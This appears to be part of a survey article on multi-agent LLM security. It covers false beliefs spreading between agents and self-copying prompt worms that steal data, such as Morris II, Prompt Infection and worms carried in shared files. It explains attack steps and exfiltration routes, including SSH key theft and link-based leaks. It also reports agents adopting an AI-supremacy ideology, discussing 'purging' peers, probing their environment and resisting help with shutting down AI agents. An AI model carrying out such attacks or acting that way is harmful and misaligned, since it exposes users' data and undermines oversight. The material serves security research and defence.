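Yan and colleagues also traced where each statement came from. A statement that refers directly to the original testimony has order one, one that refers to that statement has order two, and so on. Among agents that relied only on the false account, the average order rose from 1 to 2.66 over three rounds of discussion, which means honest agents were increasingly repeating the lie after hearing it from one another. For the true account, the average reached only 1.33.

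Yet this relaying caused only a small part of the damage. About 85% of the final gap between honest and deceptive runs was present once the agents had read the testimonies, before they discussed them. Three rounds of discussion added about nine percentage points. All the agents had read the false testimony directly, including those that relayed it.

In a further test with GPT-5.5, the key witness gave its testimony and then left. When it said nothing useful, the remaining four agents found the truth in 93 of 120 stories (78%). When it gave false testimony, the rate was about 47 percentage points lower, even though the witness was no longer there to argue for it.

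The lie misled the groups most when the witness invented a later move that nobody else had reported. An honest agent that accepted this version was not necessarily careless, because it may have seen nothing that ruled the move out, although it could still have answered that the location was unknown.

### Falsehoods that outlive their source

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one agent promoted a false claim to five honest ones over ten rounds. It could message its neighbours and publish lasting articles on a simulated web that every agent searched. Honest agents kept private notes, and those that accepted the claim published articles supporting it.

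When Yu and colleagues silenced the promoter after five rounds, acceptance among honest agents changed by less than one percentage point by the tenth, at every level of plausibility and for both of the small models they tested. The articles and notes remained, and the honest agents kept talking to one another.

This is good evidence that a false belief can last, but weaker evidence of contagion. Acceptance also stayed high when the honest agents could not publish, so the promoter's own articles may have been enough. With most models, the network's shape made little difference to how many agents accepted the claim, because an agent far from the promoter could still find its articles by searching the shared web. A single promoter reached 83% acceptance even among nine honest agents, whereas the altered agent in Ju and colleagues' chat became much less effective in a group of that size.

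### Do stronger models resist?

The same experiments covered ten models and 540 false claims. The table gives acceptance rates for seven of the models, averaged over three network shapes.

| Model | Accepts the claim when asked alone | Accepts it after ten rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.0% | 68.7% |
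| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |

The two Claude models and GPT-5.5 resisted best, but still accepted a third to a half of the claims. Size alone did not make models more resistant. In the Qwen3 family, acceptance rose from 85.0% at 8 billion parameters to 94.5% at 32 billion, and was still 91.2% for the largest model. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model with broader knowledge may find more ways to fit a false claim into what it knows. A model's answers when asked alone were also a poor predictor of what it would accept in a group. Qwen3-32B rejected every claim when asked alone but accepted nearly all of them in a group.

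Each claim placed an invented thing in a category, such as a nonexistent product in a product range. The invented things appeared in neither the models' training data nor the honest web pages, so accepting such a claim is a smaller mistake than giving up a well-known fact. Even so, Qwen models accepted 82% of the claims that Yu and colleagues rated impossible and 72% of the false claims about mathematics.

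Being good at working together doesn't necessarily protect models from false information either. In the object-tracking stories, Grok-4.5 performed best of the three models when everyone was honest but worst when one witness lied.

### Debate can help or hurt

Developers often have agents debate a question, hoping they will catch one another's mistakes. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with groups of three agents. None was trying to deceive, but one, two or all three read a false passage. For comparison, the researchers took a majority vote among three copies of the same model that answered separately, with the same number of copies reading the passage.

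With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than voting without debate. On moral questions, debate was worse by 7 to 12 percentage points because a misinformed agent that would have lost the vote sometimes persuaded the others. Groups can look robust in such tests just because the informed agents outnumber the misinformed one.

When two or all three agents had read the false passage, debating and then voting beat voting separately by up to 24 percentage points, although one of the three models, Llama 3.3, gained only on some tasks. A group in which all three had read the passage was still much less accurate than a single agent that had not. The debates used only passages that two other models had judged misleading, so ordinary errors would probably do less harm.

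The misinformed agent had more influence than its peers mainly because it disagreed more often. When agents disagreed with it, they adopted its answer no more often than they adopted any other dissenting peer's. Speaking order also mattered. The group adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24–62% of cases when that agent spoke last, and in at most 17% when it spoke first.

In Ju and colleagues' chat, by contrast, speaking last made the altered agent less effective with Vicuna and Gemma, though not with LLaMA 3. The effect of order seems to depend on how the group reaches its answer, since in some of Becker and colleagues' debates the last speaker's answer counted as the group's.

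### Fact-checkers and guardian agents

Ju and colleagues proposed, but did not build, "guardian" agents that would watch a conversation, check claims against trusted outside sources and correct errors. Later studies have tried simpler versions, with mixed results.

Becker and colleagues added a verifier that listed unsupported claims just before the vote. It changed 2–25% of final answers but never raised accuracy, and on moral questions it lowered accuracy for two of the three models. The verifier may have come too late, because the agents had already stated their solutions.

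Yan and colleagues added three observers that had seen none of the events in the story. With them in the discussion, wrong majorities fell by 90%, but correct majorities also became rarer and more groups ended up undecided. This can still be worthwhile, because the firm would rather delay a payment than send it to a thief.

Whether a checking agent helps depends heavily on what it has to check. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences, including two that use agents as checkers, called Challenger and Inspector. Against poisoned retrieval material, the attack succeeded in 29–35% of cases without a defence and 27–36% with either checker. When the attack targeted mathematics problems, the checkers raised its success rate from about 25% to about 40%. Against malicious tool results, Inspector cut the attack's success rate from 41–48% to 13–18%.

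Attackers can also mislead fact-checking agents by manipulating the web searches and databases that these agents depend on, according to the survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026). The survey describes an attack called Fact2Fiction, which predicts how a checker will break a claim into parts and plants false evidence for those parts.

Another approach is to correct messages as they move between agents. Li, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a set of realistic tasks called MisinfoTask and a defence called ARGUS. ARGUS uses the goal of the task to identify misleading information and rewrite it. Unlike the verifier in the debates, it does this before the agents have settled on an answer.

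Warning agents takes fewer resources than adding another one. Becker and colleagues added one sentence telling agents that the extra information they received might be unreliable. This recovered up to 18 percentage points of accuracy when the group voted, and did not measurably reduce accuracy when the information was true. A similar reminder had much less effect in Yu and colleagues' simulated web, where it reduced acceptance only from 84.4% to 79.7%. This may be because a sceptical agent in the debates could often answer from its own knowledge, while the models in the simulated web had no prior information about the invented products.

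Specific corrections worked better there. Acceptance fell to 57.1% when Yu and colleagues added articles refuting the claim, and to 27.8% when the platform sent a correction to every honest agent. Labelling the original web pages as official hardly helped, because those pages did not mention the false claim. But someone has to know that a claim is false before they can correct it.

Tracking the sources of claims could help before anyone knows whether the claims are true. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that local errors become group beliefs when agents treat one another's output as established and store it without checking. It recommends recording where each claim came from. With such a record, the database agent could see that three messages about the supplier's new account all go back to one email. It would still have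 to ask the supplier whether the email was genuine.

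## How does a self-copying prompt carry private data out of a system?

False information can harm a firm wherever an agent acts on it, but stolen data is useful to a thief only once it leaves the system. A data-theft attack therefore needs access to the data and a way to send it out. In a carefully designed group of agents, no single agent has both, which gives an attacker a reason to use a prompt that copies itself from one agent to another.

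### Three conditions for theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to text that an attacker may have written
- a way to send information out of the system

The third condition is easier to meet than it sounds. An agent that can load an image or open a web page can put stolen text into the address it requests, which sends the text to whoever runs the site. The agent can also put the text into the address of a link, which sends it when the user clicks.

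Sometimes one tool meets all three conditions. Willison's example is a connector for the code-sharing site GitHub. It let an agent read public bug reports that an attacker could have written, read private code, and propose changes in a way that exposed that code. Vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route through which data leaves. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying, and he advises users to avoid combining the three conditions.

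The firm appears to have followed this advice, since each of its three agents meets only one of the conditions.

### Why separate agents don't keep the conditions apart

The separation fails because the agents send each other messages, which can carry the attack to the database agent and the records back to the coding agent. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that an agent with few powers can still be useful to the attacker. For example, an agent that can only draft text can pass the attack to one that has the credentials to act.

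In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) measured how much a strict division of tools helps. They built a group of six agents to analyse financial documents, including a retrieval agent, a coding agent, a compliance agent and an orchestrator that assigned work to the others. They tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 texts for each, and counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted role. Attacks sent from one agent to another succeeded 31% of the time.

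Paul and Nandy then limited each agent to the tools its role required, using software that the agents could not change. This stopped agents from using forbidden tools, but attacks between agents still succeeded 31% of the time. These figures are the highest rates among the three older models tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. However, the measure could miss a theft like the one at the firm, where every agent stays within its role.

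An attacker can also get around checks on the user's privileges. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) studies an orchestrator with a database agent that can open private records only when the person asking has permission. No prompt from an outsider can extract the records directly, because the database agent can't open them for that person. But the outsider can plant text in data that one of the agents will read later. If an employee with full permission then asks a question, the planted text takes effect in a session where the database agent can open the records.

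### Morris II: theft through saved email

The best-known design for a self-copying prompt that steals data targets email assistants belonging to different people. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) named it Morris II in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, after the Morris worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. Morris II depends on the retrieval store where each assistant saves its user's mail.

1. The attacker sends an email to one user, and the assistant saves it in the store with the rest of the mail.
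2. Later, the user asks the assistant to draft an email, improve one or answer one. The assistant searches the store for related messages and puts them into the model's context. The attacker's email may be among them.
3. If it is, the model writes the email the user wanted, then adds a copy of the attack text and a list of private details from the other retrieved messages.
4. The user sends the email. The recipient's assistant saves it, and the cycle starts again with a different mailbox.

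The copied text contains the instruction to make a list but not the list, so each assistant makes a new one from its own user's mail. It may also pick up details from the list in the email that infected it. In one example from the paper, a short reply about the price of gas went out with the sender's personnel number, work phone number and payroll contacts.

Morris II's attack text controls what the model writes, but the email program and its user decide where the message goes, so the attacker has no dependable way to collect the details taken from each mailbox. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the aim as embarrassing users by exposing their private information to one another. An attacker who wrote to an infected user again might receive some details in the reply, but the design doesn't rely on this.

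### What decides whether the worm gets retrieved

Cohen and colleagues tested the worm on emails from Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. They picked 20 employees at random and built a store for each from 50 sent and 50 received emails, 2,000 in all. The main tests used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Google has since replaced. No real users took part, so the researchers treated every draft as if someone had sent it.

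The worm does nothing until the search retrieves it. The search uses an embedding algorithm, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers, and then returns the emails whose numbers are closest to those of the user's request. Cohen and colleagues varied the embedding algorithm and the attack email's harmless opening, and recorded how often the search found the worm.

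| Opening of the email | Embedding algorithm | Share of the store retrieved | How often the search found the worm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encyclopedia paragraph about Enron | Google, 768 numbers | 70% | 77.1% |
| Friendly congratulations | Google, 768 numbers | 70% | 19.5% |
| Encyclopedia paragraph about Enron | Google, 768 numbers | 60% | 57.1% |
| Encyclopedia paragraph about Enron | GTE, 768 numbers | 60% | 34.7% |
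| Encyclopedia paragraph about Enron | GTE, 1,024 numbers | 60% | 34.0% |
| Encyclopedia paragraph about Enron | GTE, 384 numbers | 60% | 19.9% |

The third column makes these results less impressive. A search that returns 70% of a store finds the average email 70% of the time, so the Enron paragraph was found only slightly more often than the average email. The congratulations did far worse. With the GTE algorithms, even the Enron paragraph was found much less often than the average email.

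The number of retrieved emails matters for the same reason. In the main test, Cohen and colleagues ran 1,000 trials each of drafting from a subject line, improving a draft and answering a message. When the model received 20 emails as context, the combined success rate for retrieval, exact copying of the attack text and leaking at least one private detail was about 20% both for improving drafts and for answering. The attack succeeded less often when the model drafted from a subject line, because the subject lines did not contain the word "Enron".

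Cohen and colleagues conclude that the worm would reach a new assistant with about every fifth email. But 20 emails are about a fifth of each store, so a search that picked 20 at random would find the worm just as often. The result is consistent with the search treating the worm as an average email and the model nearly always following its instructions. A separate 20-hop test supports this reading. When the researchers put the worm into the context themselves, it both copied itself and stole data more than 90% of the time until the eleventh hop.

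Retrieving more emails also makes the stolen data less accurate. When Cohen and colleagues had the worm collect only email addresses, they scored each list for completeness and correctness, with 1 as a perfect score. The average score fell from 0.78 with 10 emails in the context to 0.58 with 100, while the share of listed addresses that did not appear in the context rose from 26% to 37%. Often the model generated an address to match a colleague's name in an old thread.

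*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2025) later appeared in a revised version at ACM CCS, a computer security conference. According to the abstract posted by Cohen (2025), the worm, now called RAGworm, can also spread propaganda and promote content, and each infected assistant infects 20 others within one to three days. At the earlier rate of one infection per five emails, 20 infections would take about 100 emails, all to people whose assistants were not yet infected. Few employees send that many in three days, so the figure applies to a busy user unless the revised worm succeeds more often.

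### Prompt Infection: theft along a pipeline

Prompt Infection, the attack by Lee and Tiwari that the firm's example follows, works inside one organisation's group of agents. Unlike Morris II, it has a way to get stolen data to the attacker, because one of the agents can send data to an address the attacker chooses.

The stolen records travel in a data field inside the prompt, which each agent copies and can add to. The field can also record which tools each agent has, which helps an attacker who doesn't know how the group of agents works. The prompt includes instructions for different roles, so each agent has to work out which ones apply to it.

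Lee and Tiwari tested this with a file of invented personal data and 120 user requests, divided among email, PDF and web tasks. They counted a theft as successful if the agent that read the planted text began carrying out the attack, the database agent retrieved the data and the coding agent wrote the request to send it out. For scams, malicious links and manipulated content, they required only that the last agent produce the harmful output without including the attack text.

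The copying attack succeeded about 20% less often when agents saw partial message histories instead of full ones, because a single agent that failed to pass the text on could end the attack. With full histories, later agents could still find the text in earlier messages.

An attack that needs every agent in a chain to do its part becomes less likely to succeed as the chain grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent carries out its part correctly 90% of the time and that failures are independent. All the agents would then succeed 73% of the time in a chain of three and 53% of the time in a chain of six.

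### Why copying got in the way of theft

Data theft between agents that shared full histories was the only case where copying did not always help. It helped with three agents, but with more than three, the prompt that didn't copy itself did about 8% better. This is probably a relative difference, not percentage points, since Lee and Tiwari use the same wording for a 209% gain on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Lee and Tiwari think the reason is that theft needs more coordination than the other aims. In a scam, most agents only have to repeat the text, and the last one adds a fixed phrase. In a theft, the agents must perform different steps in the right order, and the records must survive every message between the database and the coding agent. An agent that also has to copy the attack must, in one reply, do its own step and reproduce a long text exactly except for the data field, which it changes.

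As with CORBA, copying the prompt helps the attacker little when every agent can already read every message. Each additional agent may also copy the prompt incompletely or skip a step.

The failures that Lee and Tiwari recorded fit this account, although they did not test it directly. GPT-3.5 Turbo took no action or produced an error more often than GPT-4o, especially when the attack included copying, and it made more incomplete copies. When an attack on GPT-4o failed, it was usually because the model ignored it. This explains 66% of the failed attacks with copying, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o was therefore better at spotting the attack but also better at carrying it out once infected. Copying may be easier for newer models.

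### A harder test for the email worm

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested the email worm with a more realistic search. They used one Enron employee's mailbox and ten questions the employee might ask, such as how to complete a certain kind of deal. The search returned only the five best matches. An attack email with an opening like the encyclopedia paragraph in Morris II was almost never retrieved.

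For each question, Chang and colleagues then computed a ten-token opening that moved the planted email up the search results. With this opening, the search found the email in nearly every trial. The computation cost as little as $0.21 per question, and the attacker did not need to see the rest of the mailbox.

The attacker has to guess what the user will ask, and it helps to know which embedding algorithm the assistant uses. An opening computed for one small Qwen algorithm worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's, but openings computed for OpenAI's algorithm worked on most of the others. Searches that combine several methods or re-rank their results could make the attack harder, but Chang and colleagues did not test them.

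The worm did not always spread after it was retrieved. The payload in this test was a phishing link. With the best opening that Chang and colleagues found, GPT-4o put the link into 84% of its emails but copied the attack text into only 18%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini added the link 74% of the time and copied the text 64% of the time. An assistant running GPT-4o would therefore often send a phishing link without infecting the recipient's assistant. Chang and colleagues say GPT-4o was more cautious about openly harmful wording, such as the word "worm", so a less obvious text might have spread further.

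### Stealing files from one agent or several

The same researchers also tested a theft that didn't involve self-copying. A planted email led the system to run a program that sent out the user's SSH keys, which are files that let anyone who has them log in to other computers. They tried this on a single agent with access to email and code, and then on a group in which one agent read the mail and another wrote the code. Each percentage comes from ten questions and five repetitions.

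| How the attack text reached the model | GPT-4o, one agent | GPT-4o, group | GPT-4o-mini, one agent | GPT-4o-mini, group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers placed it in the context | 2% | 58% | 4% | 54% |
| Email began with the user's question | 2% | 56% | 18% | 56% |
| Email began with a computed opening | 4% | 72% | 26% | 42% |
| Email began with both | 2% | 80% | 22% | 36% |

Splitting the work among agents made the theft easier in every row. As a single agent, GPT-4o almost always refused or ignored the request. In the group, the coding agent saw only a piece of code from another agent, not the planted email or the user's question. Chang and colleagues suggest that it had little reason to suspect the code. The firm's coding agent is in the same position when the database agent sends it a request.

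The comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing the work, because Chang and colleagues also rewrote the attack text for the group, using a template designed for multi-agent systems. Some of the rise from 2% to 80% may therefore come from better wording. The result still shows that a group can be very vulnerable even when its model looks cautious alone.

### Other models and other ways out

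Marinelli (2025), in *Responsible Development of Offensive AI*, reproduced the email worm on Falcon3, an open model released in December 2024. Marinelli reports that the attack still works, but doesn't give its success rate, how much data it collected or how many assistants it infected. Marinelli also compared the worm's embedding with those of emails from Hillary Clinton's time as Secretary of State, and found it close to messages about Libya. An ordinary search could therefore return the worm, but the comparison doesn't show that it would outrank the genuine emails, which Chang and colleagues found to be the hard part.

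*Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) demonstrates an attack on Google's Gemini assistant that sends stolen data to the attacker through the web browser. The attacker sends an email with instructions in its subject line. When the assistant reads them, it opens an address on the attacker's site that contains the subject of another email in the inbox. The paper also describes a worm built on this method. It would send the user's data and contacts to the attacker through the browser, then email the same instructions to those contacts. Unlike Morris II, this worm would both spread between users and deliver the data to the attacker.

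Newer models can take part in a related attack. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies personal assistants with separate memories and no direct contact. The assistants read and write files for their users, and the users share these files with one another. In early versions of the attack, an infected assistant had to remember the whole text and write it into its next file, and the text got worse with each hop. In the main version, the assistant remembers only the attacker's goal and an instruction to send each new file through an outside service, which inserts a complete copy of the attack and returns the file.

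The researchers optimised the attack text for each model, then tested it in simulated workplaces and households that they had not used for the optimisation. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the text reached 60–80% of the assistants in the larger simulations, over up to eight hops. The researchers do not classify the attack as data theft, because the assistant gets its file back. But the outside service receives the whole file first, and its operator could keep a copy. One of the simulated settings was healthcare operations, where such files could contain patients' details.

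This version works only if the assistant can contact the attacker's service. OpenClaw, the agent software used in the tests, allows requests to any public web address by default. Limiting requests to a short list of approved addresses would block that contact and also stop the firm's coding agent from sending customer records to a stranger. It would do little against Morris II, because in that attack the private details leave in an email that the user meant to send.

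## Must the text copy itself exactly to keep spreading?

The outside service in *Share-Borne AI Virus* makes up for lost replication fidelity, which is how much of the original text or meaning survives a hop. Some attacks fail unless nearly all of the text survives. Others keep spreading even after their message has become almost unrecognizable, though by then they may be of little use to the attacker.

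### What makes the copy

If a hostile email spreads through a shared retrieval store, every agent that retrieves it reads the original wording. If an agent follows an instruction in the text to copy it, the copy's accuracy depends on how well the model repeats a long passage. If an agent believes the email and explains it in its own words, the idea may survive even if none of the wording does. Many attacks combine these methods. Morris II, for example, uses both a retrieval store and a copying instruction.

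*EVOMAL* (2026) studied coding agents that write their own skills and save them in a library. In each round, the researchers replaced half of the library with new entries. With agents running Qwen3, the infection rate rose from 34.6% to 66.7% over five rounds when the attacker's original skill stayed in the library. When the researchers withdrew that skill after the first round, the rate still rose to 68%, because the agents' own infected skills kept the attack going. A stored copy wasn't enough by itself, since agents also had to copy the attack into new skills and later searches had to find those skills.

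### How small copying errors add up

Cohen and colleagues tested how long Morris II survives repeated copying. They put the assistants of 20 employees in a random order and gave the first assistant the worm, along with ordinary stored emails from its employee. The assistant wrote an email on a subject taken from the employee's sent mail, and this email carried the worm to the next assistant. They repeated the test with 50 random orders. A hop from one assistant to the next counted as successful only if the email repeated the attack text exactly and revealed at least one private detail.

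With ten emails in the context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still succeeded nearly 100% of the time at the twentieth hop, while Gemini 1.5 Pro succeeded 64%. Developers have since replaced both models, but the results illustrate how errors accumulate.

Suppose each hop succeeds with the same probability f, and a chain that fails once never recovers. The chance that a chain is still intact after n hops is then fⁿ. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, f²⁰ = 0.64, which gives a success rate of about 97.8% per hop. At 90% per hop, only 12% of chains would last 20 hops.

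| Success rate per hop | Chains intact after 10 hops | Chains intact after 20 hops | Hops until half the chains have failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 69 |
| 97.8% | 80% | 64% | 31 |
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 7 |
| 73% | 4% | 0.2% | 2 |

The 73% in the last row, from *Share-Borne AI Virus*, is the estimated chance that an attack continues for another hop when the assistants have to carry it in their own memories.

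The 97.8% is a rough figure. With 50 chains, sampling error alone means the true success rate at hop 20 could be about 50% to 76%, or 96.6% to 98.6% per hop. The rate may not be constant either. In the main test, with Gemini 1.5 Flash, more than 90% of chains were intact until hop 11. If the loss rate had stayed constant, at least 82% would have been intact at hop 20, but only 40–80% were, depending on the number of emails in the context. Cohen and colleagues attribute the decline to the model's randomness. Randomness alone would cause a similar rate of loss at every hop, so something may also build up in the emails as they pass from one assistant to the next.

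The test leaves out the search and counts any change to the text as a failure. Cohen and colleagues point out that a slightly altered text might work just as well, so the worm may have kept working for longer than the test measured.

### A team of six coding agents

An attack that spreads by persuasion can survive much larger changes. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied such attacks in August 2026, first in the team of coding agents that took up ideas about whales and AI supremacy. The first agent carried the ideology. The other five took coding tasks from a queue, shared a set of files, messaged one another and kept notes in private memory files. Each agent had 30 turns.

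Two of the ideologies, concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems, were benign. The harmful ones were AI supremacy and the dominance of a single country, which the researchers tested with China, the United States and Germany. They refined the starting prompts by automated selection, keeping the versions that spread best.

At the end of each run, the software warned the agents that it was about to wipe their context and gave them one more turn to record what mattered to them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored each memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. An agent that only repeated a story about whales scored 1. To score 3, it had to take up the cause, for example by proposing ways to protect whales. The researchers also tried judging whole transcripts and questioning agents afterwards, but found those results too noisy.

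When the first agent could message everyone, the AI supremacy ideology spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The benign ideologies spread much more widely. In one AI welfare run, a GPT-5.4 agent ended with a note proposing that machines have a right to protection against arbitrary memory erasure. DeepSeek V3.2 was an exception for AI welfare because it failed to write to its memory file, which the researchers attributed mainly to limited ability.

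More capable models may resist harmful ideologies better, but this comparison can't establish that. The models differ in other ways, and the researchers refined the harmful prompts only on Gemini 3 Flash, after failing to find any that worked on Claude Haiku 4.5. Extreme behaviour was also rare, with agents probing their cloud environment in only one of 20 AI supremacy trials.

Spreading was much harder in the other network shape, where the first agent could message only one colleague, who could message the remaining four. The attack usually failed at the second hop, so few agents adopted the ideology, but in some trials the colleague converted others.

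The prompts may be part of the reason. The researchers had selected them in the fully connected team, where the first agent could talk to everyone, so a prompt could score well even if no other agent passed it on. For the same reason, the fully connected results are weaker evidence of contagion, as are those from Ju and colleagues' group chat. There were some signs of second-hand spread. In the whale run, agents that had started out clean messaged one another about the project. In runs with harmful ideologies, agents that became infected during the run discussed converting or "purging" the others.

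### A chain of agents that start afresh

Papadopoulos and colleagues built a second experiment to measure repeated hops, in which agents meet in pairs. Each agent has its own isolated computer, an empty memory file and a SOUL.md file. The SOUL.md file normally contains OpenClaw's default text, which gives general advice about being helpful and careful.

1. The researchers replace the first agent's SOUL.md with the attack text.
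2. Several copies of this agent each meet a different clean agent. Both agents in a pair have ten turns and can send messages, but they don't have to.
3. A judge model checks whether each clean agent has become infected. The researchers discard the agents that have not.
4. The software wipes the infected agents' conversations but leaves their files. These agents then meet new clean agents.

The researchers run the same number of meetings at every hop and divide them evenly among the infected agents. This keeps the experiment manageable even when an attack would otherwise spread exponentially. The share of clean agents infected at each hop is an estimate of p, the chance that a single meeting passes the attack on. An outbreak tends to grow if each infected agent meets more than 1/p clean ones.

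Wiping the conversation makes this test harder than the one with the coding team. The coding team's first agent could repeat its message for the whole run, but an infected agent in the chain restarts with only its files. Whatever it wrote in them has to make it start spreading the attack again.

### The message fades while the spreading continues

For the ideologies, the researchers measured spreading and belief separately. An agent counted as infected if its files contained something it was likely to pass on, even if it no longer resembled the original ideology. To measure belief, they let the agent look through its files, then asked it questions meant to draw out the ideology. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2. In one test of the AI welfare ideology, a user said they were about to shut down some outdated AI agents and asked for tips. An infected agent replied that it was the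 wrong one to ask, because its files described a pact to treat other minds as having inherent worth.

The researchers first tried the prompts from the coding team. The prompts about AI supremacy and German dominance failed to infect even the first clean agent, and the one about whale welfare lasted only a few hops. The prompts about AI welfare, Chinese dominance and American dominance spread through all ten hops, but belief scores were low and tended to fall along the way.

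The researchers selected new texts by testing them in the chain itself, and these did better. Some kept their ideology mostly intact over many hops. Others did well in the two-hop selection tests but lost their ideology in longer chains. Their belief scores fell but their infection rates did not, so agents kept infecting one another with a changed message.

| Ideology | What agents passed on at first | What they passed on later |
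| --- | --- | --- |
| AI supremacy | Humans decide the goals, but machines are better at everything needed to reach them | Keep the protocol going until humans set a goal |
| AI welfare | AI systems have rights and moral standing | Treat the next agent as real, and ask it to do the same |
| American dominance | AI agents exist only because of American technology | AI agents depend on the Linux computers they run on |

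An attacker who tried to create AI supremacists would end up with agents waiting for human instructions. Papadopoulos and colleagues give two reasons why the ideology changed as it spread. Many agents were reluctant to overwrite their default SOUL.md, so they merged the ideology with the helpful character that file describes. They also retold the message in their own words, which usually made it shorter and often more acceptable to other agents.

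The design of the chain helps explain why the habit of passing something on survived. Only agents with something to pass on reached the next hop, so each hop selected for that habit but not for the ideology. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that make altered copies of themselves. When the score on a perception task decided which copies survived, the score improved until it was perfect. In another line of copies, a story that had no effect on survival drifted from the original.

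Retelling can also push ordinary texts in a consistent direction. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), language models passed texts along a chain while the researchers tracked the texts' length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity. Small biases in each retelling could add up and draw the texts towards particular levels, which the paper calls attractors. The pull was stronger for toxicity than for length. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) used chains of 100 retellings and concluded that they filter information in ways that human readers may miss or even prefer. Neither study tested attacks, but the gradual softening of the harmful ideologies fits their findings.

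A mixed population of agents would probably distort a message faster. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models translated texts repeatedly between languages, and adding more languages or models to the chain often increased the distortion. Papadopoulos and colleagues also expect ideologies to survive less well among more varied agents.

An influence can even spread without a message that anyone could retell. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, gave one agent a prompt containing tokens that had no apparent connection to the concept they wanted to promote. The resulting bias spread through a six-agent network in both shapes they tested, becoming weaker but not disappearing. This kind of attack may be able to shift a preference, but it would be a poor way to pass on a bank account number or a command.

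### Selection favours exact copies

To stop the message from changing, an attacker can tell each agent to copy it word for word. Automated selection also produced such instructions, and many of the texts that kept their ideology told agents to reproduce at least part of the text exactly. Papadopoulos and colleagues compare these texts to quines, which are computer programs that print their own source code. Gemini 3 Flash often replaced its entire SOUL.md with such a text. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less likely to do this, so the texts that worked on it had it create extra files and share those verbatim.

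Exact copying gives a detector a fixed text to look for, and it can interfere with everything else the agent does. Papadopoulos and colleagues mention an earlier attack that used specially computed strings. A model that read such a string repeated it immediately, so the string spread well, but the agent could do no other work. That would suit an attacker who wants to block a group of agents, but not one who needs them to steal data.

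Exact copying is most useful when the payload is a specific action, since an agent can't carry out a command if an important part is missing. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested four actions:

- creating a text file that advertises a cryptocurrency
- altering git, a tool for tracking changes to code, so that it secretly marks the files an agent saves with it
- deleting files from a user's home directory
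- downloading and running an install script from an unknown source

All four texts told agents to copy them word for word, and the agents usually did. The researchers checked whether each agent had added the spreading instructions to its files and whether it had performed the action. Infection rates dipped at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant. The dip occurred mostly because agents merged the text with their default SOUL.md.

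The first agent, whose SOUL.md contained only the attack, infected 61% of the agents it met. Among later infected agents, 88% kept the text in SOUL.md, and these infected 55% of the agents they met. The rest stored it in other files and spread it much less often, so later agents averaged about 50%. An outbreak would therefore grow if each infected agent met more than about two clean ones.

Meetings failed for different reasons at different stages. The first agent almost always tried to spread the attack, so its failures came from the other agent, for example when that agent refused. Later agents with the text in SOUL.md were themselves the cause of failure in 23% of meetings, for instance because they never mentioned it. In the other meetings they succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 62% for the first agent. The later agents were no less convincing, but they were less reliable at bringing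 the attack up. Leftover work distracted one of them, which found files from an unfinished book-tracking app in its workspace and asked its partner about the next task instead of spreading the attack.

An agent can also pass on a payload without carrying it out. Some agents infected with the install-script attack inspected the script before running it, so fewer agents performed the action exactly as instructed.

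These rates apply to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the models the researchers used most. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread any of the texts, and a short warning in the system prompt protected the more susceptible models. The researchers also tried several times to use the selection method to produce a text that would make agents leak secrets, but it never spread with Claude Haiku 4.5 and had only some success with Gemini 3 Flash.

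### Altered copies that spread better

The text can still change as it spreads, even when it includes an instruction to copy it exactly. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran the four action attacks for 20 hops, with 20 meetings at each hop, and compared the later texts with the originals. They deleted every file except SOUL.md between hops, which made the changes easier to follow but the setting less realistic.

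All four attacks were still spreading at hop 20. Altered versions of the git and file-deletion attacks appeared but soon died out, and most of the surviving texts were identical to the original. The install-script attack lost part of its text and then stayed fairly stable. The cryptocurrency advertisement split into two groups, one that stayed fairly close to the original and changed gradually, and another that diverged completely.

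The researchers then tested each surviving version in 50 new meetings. Some altered versions of the advertisement and the install-script attack infected more agents than the originals. The successful changes included crediting a named agent with introducing the text and replacing commands with milder wording. One late version of the advertisement told agents they were free to rewrite or abandon it.

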